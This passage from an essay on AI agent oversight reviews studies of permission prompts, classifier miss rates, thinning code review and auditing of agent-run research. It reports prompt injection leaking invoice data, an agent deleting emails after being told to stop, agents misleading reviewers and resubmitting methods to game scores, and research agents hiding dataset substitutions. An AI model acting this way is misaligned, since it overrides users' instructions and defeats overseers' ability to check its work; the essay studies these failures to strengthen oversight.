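Commands are often hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the users had let actions through automatically, in 31 the prompts were uninformative, and some involved both. One prompt asked for permission to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

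A command can also be clear and still mislead the person approving it, because the harm comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the report contains the raw rows that the user had ruled out sending.

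In their experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about such requests, half of them malicious. One group saw a conventional prompt and approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests and 91.7 per cent of the harmless ones. A second group also saw the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient, and approved 43.3 per cent of the unsafe requests and 90.0 per cent of the harmless ones. A third group had the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions as well, and approved 32.5 and 87.5 per cent respectively. For the last group, the interface combined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do, and participants approved 24.2 and 85.8 per cent. The difference between the last two groups may be due to chance, and the analysis was exploratory. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The exact details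 cut unsafe approvals by about 12 percentage points, and the instruction and log together cut them by about 11 more.

The statement also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds, and at that pace a hundred prompts take 55 minutes. It did not help with violations that depended on a link across several steps. Participants approved seven of 30 unsafe requests of this kind whether they saw the log or the statement. AI development has many such dependencies. For example, the reward for shorter reasoning in the invented recipe might be introduced by changing one number in one file. A user could read and approve every command that led to that change without learning that it would make misbehaviour harder to detect.

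### Experiments on supervising an agent

People seem to catch a much larger share of bad actions when those actions are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a pass to an airport lounge. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 per cent of the required actions. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but more than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, while the testers met one dangerous command in a session. The tasks and the people also differed, so rarity is only a likely explanation. Harmful actions are rare in ordinary coding, so the testers' result is probably the better guide to it.

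Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until a prompt appeared. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the overreach, and overall they blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than those asked to approve every action. Participants in every group said they felt in control.

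*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies in which confidence was an equally poor guide. In each, 12 participants checked the work of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, ten of 12 attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer despite human supervision. The last study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this interface, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process was reasonable.

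Active checking can also give a false impression of effective oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably.

Supervision can still help. In the experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising an agent. They often avoided the designs by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they also narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

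### Fewer prompts, with interruption when needed

Many developers have moved away from constant approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four ways they oversee agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8 per cent of software practitioners said they review changes step by step.

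Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defends this shift. New Claude Code users approve every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

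The testers' fatigue makes a strong case against constant prompts, but the case for interruption is weaker. Anthropic's list of common reasons for interrupting starts with supplying missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent), and does not include stopping a dangerous action. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Interruption also requires someone to be watching. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary interviews in which six of eight participants said that being able to take over still left them uncertain about when to check.

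Zhou and colleagues therefore had the agent stop at a few points, chosen by weighing the time spent on checks against the time needed to redo work after an error. Of 48 participants, 81 per cent preferred this to confirming only at the end, and they finished 13.54 per cent faster. The calculation assumes that redoing the work fixes the error, which isn't true once an agent has leaked a file or wiped a database. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction could not block the deletions because the agent was able to ignore it.

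People also don't necessarily read prompts more closely when they get fewer of them. For a third group of Yan's participants, an AI model approved eight acceptable actions itself and left the participants to decide on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreach, no improvement on the people who answered all 18 prompts. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, so reducing the number of prompts could still help over a full working day.

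With fewer prompts, more depends on whatever decides for the user. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such overstepping could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. At the measured rates of 17 and 0.4 per cent, the classifier would let through about two of the ten harmful actions in the example and block about four harmless ones, almost the same result as the attentive user.

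The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that testers were asked to approve, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that it let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate by barely half a percentage point. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval is unsafe but points out that the classifier still misses 11 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

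AI developers have plenty of such infrastructure. At Anthropic, a Claude agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and the classifier flagged the commands. METR, an organisation that assesses frontier AI, examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, those agents often have permissions comparable to an employee's, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of their actions.

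A sensible arrangement would reserve prompts for the few irreversible actions, state the consequences in plain words and include an occasional planted test request. Even then, a refusal stops only one action, and the agent looks for another way to finish the task. Someone who objects to the training recipe has to reject the finished code change, which they can do only if they review the code.

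## Code review in AI projects: more code per reviewer

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base. Before anyone merges it into the code that everybody uses, a colleague can review it. The reviewer sees the lines that the change would add and remove, along with a short description, and can comment on single lines, ask for changes or approve. Many teams configure their repository, which stores a project's code and its history, so that nobody can merge a change without another person's approval.

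At the invented company, the agent's training recipe might arrive as a pull request that changes fourteen files. Unlike a permission prompt, the pull request shows the reviewer the whole change, and if the reviewer rejects it, none of it enters the shared code until someone addresses the objection. But the reviewer still has to notice the one line that rewards shorter reasoning.

Reviewing is also how programmers come to understand code they did not write. Bodkin and colleagues describe review as fundamentally about understanding code. They cite Bacchelli and Bird (2013), who found that understanding the change was reviewers' main difficulty, and McIntosh and colleagues (2014), who found that participation in review predicted the quality of the released software, measured by its defects.

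When one person writes a change and another reviews it, at least two people know how it works. If an agent writes the change and the person who assigned the task doesn't read the result, the reviewer is the first person to look at the code. If the reviewer only glances at it, nobody at the company knows what the code does, even though two people's names are on it.

### More code, fewer comments per line

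Bodkin and colleagues measured how review has changed in public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers host and review code. They studied 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, of which 179 were prominent AI developers and the rest were larger organisations with notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter. The researchers gave each pull request eight weeks to collect reviews and comments, so that recent ones wouldn't seem less reviewed just because they were newer.

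Among 337 people who contributed regularly in all four quarters, the median amount of code per person rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to about 17,700, an increase of 183 per cent. The increase was 202 per cent for those with detectable AI use, and the others also more than doubled their output.

People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of merged changes without detected AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate for changes with detected AI use was usually lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes.

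The rate was far lower for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a volume that requires some automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20 per cent in June 2026. In projects active throughout, the decline was smaller, to a median of 40 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone and did not check how much of the accounts' code AI had written.

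The high-volume accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7 to 15.2 per cent, enough to affect the overall review rate. When the monthly counts for all types of account are added together, the share of merged changes that another person had reviewed fell from 76 per cent in early 2024 to 68 per cent in June 2026. The number of unreviewed changes merged each month rose from about 4,000 to about 16,000 over the same period, partly because more projects were active.

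Comments fell much further than review rates did. The table leaves out the high-volume accounts, and its last two rows are calculated from the study's totals of lines and reviewed changes.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
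| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their 2024 baseline for changes without detected AI use and to 36 per cent for changes with it. Both groups have the same baseline because Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI-written changes in the baseline quarter.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same fall. If reviewers spend as many hours in total as before and there is 2.83 times as much code, the time per line falls to 1/2.83, or 35 per cent, of what it was. Reviewers may have run out of time, but nobody measured their time, and the factor of 2.83 describes 337 regular contributors, whereas the comment figures cover everyone. The factor is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.10 to 3.64, so the time per line could be anywhere from 27 to 48 per cent of what it was.

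The table suggests that much of the fall in comments per line happened because changes got bigger. Reviewers left about 1.1 comments on each reviewed change in June 2026, only a quarter fewer than the 1.45 in early 2024. The rest of the fall comes from spreading the comments over more lines. The line counts also include automatically generated files and copies of other people's code, which reviewers have little reason to read. AI reviewers may catch slips that a person used to point out, or AI-written code may contain fewer of them. Still, a long change is no easier to understand than a short one, and a reviewer who makes the same number of comments on twice as many lines has probably looked at each line less closely.

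Comments are only a proxy for reviewers' attention. A reviewer can study a change for an hour and leave no comments, and at least 74 per cent of ordinary merged changes had no human comment on any line.

The study also undercounts AI use, because it relies on traces such as a tool's signature in the record of a change. Some tools leave no trace, and some ways of merging erase it. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by mid-2026 and call this a minimum. The "no AI detected" column therefore includes some AI-written code, which may be why its comment rate fell almost as far. The figures also do not describe the private code of frontier companies. Bodkin and colleagues use them to support their own proposal, an audit of whether staff can explain their work. They acknowledge that staff may understand their work well even if such numbers change, or poorly even if the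 numbers stay stable.

Other studies of open-source projects differ on how much scrutiny AI-written changes get. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost no changes without review, whether people or agents wrote them. Both findings can be true, because a median counts every project equally and a few busy projects may account for most of the unreviewed changes.

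*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that projects that skip some reviews skipped them for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes. These projects seem to be deliberately reviewing the changes that look risky, though safety-critical changes can look routine. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than people's did, although they also merged faster.

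### A company that doubled its output

Internal records from one unnamed company give a closer view of how much each reviewer has to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. By the end of the study, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, and about 90 per cent of the requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The paper's cautious estimate is that AI itself increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

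Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of developers reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. These percentages understate the shift because they don't reflect the growth in the total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, divided roughly as follows.

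| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with a written comment grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer wrote around three a month throughout. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the additional reviews were either approvals without comment or done by AI. The company's records therefore support the assumption of constant review time better than the open-source data do.

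A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it and found it sound. People who reviewed AI-written changes also seem to have taken them seriously. Compared with the same developer's other changes in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written changes got about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the merge. The 99 changes that no person reviewed are the worrying ones. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through with an AI review and an automatic approval, so no person could have refused them.

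### What a flat revert rate can show

If review had become too thin, more bad code would probably have got through. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, are a common sign of bad code. At the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

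The favourable reading is that review was still adequate. Perhaps AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or the silent approvals had never caught much, so that losing some of them cost little. But a revert requires someone to discover the fault first. Let *d* be the share of changes with a serious fault, and *q* the chance that someone finds the fault and undoes the change. Then

revert rate = *d* × *q*.

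The revert rate can stay the same even when more changes are faulty. Suppose that 4 per cent of changes used to be faulty and developers found and reverted half of those, a revert rate of 2 per cent. If 8 per cent are now faulty and developers find and revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2 per cent. Having fewer people read the code could plausibly cause both shifts. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert, and agents make that easy. Bug fixes per developer at the company grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

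He and colleagues conclude only that the figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality and cannot rule out some loss of quality. That seems right, since many changes that broke the product within days would probably have shown up in the figures. In AI development, the more important faults may never lead to a revert. The recipe that rewards shorter reasoning works as its author intended and raises the programming score, so nobody has a reason to undo it. The other purpose of review was to make sure someone at the company understands the code, which a revert rate doesn't measure.

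A company could separate *d* from *q* by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after, at the same depth. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a fault rate of 4 per cent from one of 8 per cent, it would need about 550 changes from each period. At an hour per change, the work would take 1,100 hours of scarce expert time. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues that would take less time. For each fault that came to light, the company would record how severe it was, how long it took to surface and what review it had received. If serious faults surface later and later, *q* is probably falling.

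### Reading code inside the AI companies

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, states that Claude writes more than four fifths of the code the company merges. According to Fortune (2026), the report also says that engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If each engineer spent as many hours on review as before, they would have an eighth of the time for each line. Reviewers have to read the additional code even if it doesn't amount to progress.

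Favaro and Clark, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, warn that if people can't keep up with Claude's output, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is already the bottleneck inside Anthropic. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the company now runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes.

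Under the Beijing red line, AI development should wait for human review, so a review bottleneck is not a defect. As long as the bottleneck remains, people still decide which changes are accepted. A company can ease it by training more reviewers, slowing development or asking less of each review. The company that He and colleagues studied kept pace mostly by letting work bypass its human reviewers, and an AI developer racing its competitors has the same incentive.

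Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2026 that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, but he did not say what the approval involves. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on its third step, moving towards the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues write that on the third step, development is automated, automatic reviews are among the safeguards, and people deal only with exceptions. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither step includes a check on whether people understand the code.

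Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes in a 2026 personal statement on AI risk that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore, and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models drive. An OpenAI researcher known by the pseudonym roon says that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of the model to read what the first one wrote, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June report recalls days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

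All three people describe their own work, and two have jobs in which their judgment is supposed to be the check on the models, although three people cannot speak for thousands of colleagues and Selsam, who wrote to warn about the risk, had no reason to play it down. His phrase also names two different problems, losing the will to read code and losing the ability. A company can give reviewers more time, but those who have lost the will to read code will still sign off on the model's summary, and those who have lost the ability could read every line and still miss the fault.

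### Can people judge code that they no longer write?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating more of a process can make it harder for people to oversee, notably because their skills deteriorate. Programmers who write code every day get practice in noticing how it goes wrong, which helps them review code. When agents take over the writing, programmers lose that practice while the amount of code they have to judge goes up.

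Shen and Tamkin tested part of this in a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower and did not finish significantly faster. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, so a typical engineer from the AI group would have scored below roughly 77 per cent of the other group. Shen and Tamkin found that the AI group did worse at conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, all of which a reviewer needs.

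In the screen recordings, engineers who used the assistant but still engaged with the material tended to keep learning, while those who delegated the work to it tended to learn less. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who engaged may simply have been more motivated.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes an experiment with the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants access to an AI assistant, and those participants later scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it. The gains were largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had asked it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. The two experiments conflict on whether AI helps or harms learning overall, but both suggest that people learn less when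 they have AI produce the finished work, which is what a person does when assigning a task to a coding agent.

Programmers who use AI may not even remember their own code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs and then tried to recall a line of their code. Of those who worked without AI, 85 per cent recalled a line accurately, compared with 48 per cent of those who used it. Two days later, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The AI group had spent about half as long on one of the tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Students may also understand code they cannot recall. But they had written this code themselves, and a reviewer has usually spent less time with a change than its author has.

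These results apply more to people who are learning than to experienced engineers. Shen and Tamkin's engineers were new to the library, and someone who wrote code by hand for fifteen years can probably draw on that experience for a long time. The danger is greater for engineers who direct agents from their first week on the job and will be the senior reviewers in a decade. Among developers at the company that He and colleagues studied, managers increased their output most after adopting AI, by about 86 per cent. He and colleagues think AI is letting managers who had shipped little code contribute more. If so, people with little recent practice were adding code that others had to review.

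A more direct test would randomly assign engineers of similar experience either to direct agents for a year or to keep writing much of their code themselves. Both groups would then review the same pull requests, some with planted faults. If the engineers who had directed agents missed more faults, more reviewers or more review hours would not be enough. The company would also have to keep some engineers writing code, even though agents could do it faster.

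## Research done by AI agents: what a reviewer can judge from the results

AI agents also run experiments and draw conclusions from them, and someone has to judge whether a conclusion is right before a company acts on it. Code reviewers can see the whole change, but research reviewers usually start from a paper or summary that omits most of what the agent did. They can also read the code, search the logs of the agent's steps, or repeat the experiment. These checks take time, and agents can produce hundreds of results.

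### Two papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked researchers who wrote them to grade what the agents produced. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders knew the questions better than an ordinary referee would. Ordinary refereeing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

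Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in their verdicts.

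For one question, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate because new data differed from the old, before anyone knew the correct answers. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

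Any careful reader could have made that objection, but Nguyen's other objections required knowledge of the field. He recognised that the detector the agent recommended instead reused methods from two earlier papers. He knew that the code for a rival method was public, so the agent didn't need to compare its detector with its own imitation of that method. He also knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so he could tell that its narrow finding was correct and only its sweeping conclusion was unsupported.

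The other question was whether a language model's personality traits correspond to directions in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the original paper, pointed out that this might be circular, since the training texts were full of such words. He also asked why the agent had picked those five traits instead of using an established scheme from psychology. The agent also reported that its trained models did not misbehave. Africa knew that these kinds of misbehaviour are hard to produce even on purpose, so he suspected the agent's training dataset was too small. A reader who did not know this might have found the result reassuring.

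All these faults were visible in the finished papers, but only to people who had spent months on the same questions. Companies delegate questions to agents partly to avoid that work, so their approvers will rarely be as well prepared as Nguyen and Africa were.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. They listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. An approver should therefore see all the reviews, not only those the agent mentions. But Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers recognise quality, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two bad papers.

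Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Some of the study's lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A second run of the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool, again produced weak experiments and no new contribution. But nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these, and agents do much better when they only have to raise a well-defined score.

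### What a paper can leave out

Even an expert can't detect some faults by reading a paper, because the agent never wrote down what it did. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such faults in two open-source systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have memorised the answers.

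In one test, researchers flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80 or 70 per cent, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs. In those runs and two others, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. Without that disclosure, a reader would see an impressive result that appeared to come from the standard data.

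Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. Researchers are supposed to set test data aside until the end, because picking the best of many attempts by its test score makes a method look better than it is. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap and chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Someone who reads only the final paper sees a good result but not the discarded attempts.

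To find out how much more an auditor can detect with better records, researchers assembled 200 projects for each of four faults: poorly chosen benchmarks, training on test data, misleading measures and selective reporting. Half of each set had the fault. The auditor, Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to decide which projects were faulty.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
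| Correct decisions | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code helped most with training on test data, where correct decisions rose from 45.5 to 80.0 per cent. Luo and colleagues added the logs and code together in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each helped.

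Even the better figures would leave people with a lot of work. If 50 of 1,000 projects were faulty, an auditor with these error rates would flag 39 of them along with 285 sound ones, so only about one in eight flagged projects would be faulty.

The auditor was a 2025 model and the researchers had planted some of the faults, so neither column measures how well human reviewers would do. But the main reason for the difference also applies to people. If a paper does not mention that the agent replaced the dataset, even an expert cannot reliably tell from the text.

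### Letting a score decide

A company could instead avoid judging papers by giving agents problems where a measurement shows whether a solution works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for a small open model, trained it with each method for about 30 minutes and saw the scores.

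The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A model that starts at 40 on a scale to 100 and reaches 70 has a closed fraction of 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes the root. A method that reaches 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third therefore gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 0.53. A method with 0.4 on all three gets 0.4. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

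The agents could still have found tricks that work only on those benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always reduced the misbehaviour in an automated audit that tries to provoke it over several turns of conversation.

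For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and trained models with them. On all seven failures, the agents found a method that outscored the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But only the agents could learn from each score and try again. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while there were only about four human ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and their scores had some random error, the best of 150 would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations of that error too high, compared with about one for the best of four. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest, and conclude only that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

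People chose the failures and the benchmarks and set the rules, but a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 approved each method. It read the code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or borrowed answers from a stronger model. The agent also had to write a short paper before seeing any results, so that people could follow the method later, and another Claude monitor compared the code with that paper. Each approval covered only the exact code reviewed, and the evaluation program scored only approved code. This solves a problem from the invented training recipe, where one approval might also have covered next week's changes. However, no person had to approve a method, and the monitor was the same model as the agents it checked.

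After the runs, a further check, again by AI models, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. One of these agents reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the eight attempts produced a top-three method. These figures include only the cheating that the monitors caught.

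In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent in an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered the same ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, so a high score is only weak evidence that the model avoids others.

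Scores can replace a reviewer's judgment only where people already know what to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in other cases, alignment research may convince both people and agents and still contain serious errors. A company could then fail to align its next model while believing it had succeeded, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

### Proofs that a computer can check

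Mathematics has a much stronger check, because proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language exact enough for a computer to check every step. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented a model's attempts at ten research problems and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced in an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, by the count in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

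The other results still depended on human readers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the papers took from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, so presumably nobody had formalised that argument. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

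When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. A referee no longer has to follow a hundred pages of argument, but must still check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalise it as "for every number *n*, there are primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *n*, that differ by at most 2". This doesn't require *p* and *q* to be different, so taking the same prime twice satisfies it. The statement is then equivalent to there being infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the twin prime conjecture would remain open. A reviewer must also check the definitions that a statement relies on, where such mistakes are harder to notice. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra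 Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* likewise leaves experts to validate the translation from ordinary mathematics into code.

Lean can't establish whether a result is new, either. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. A proof also can't confirm how someone obtained it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

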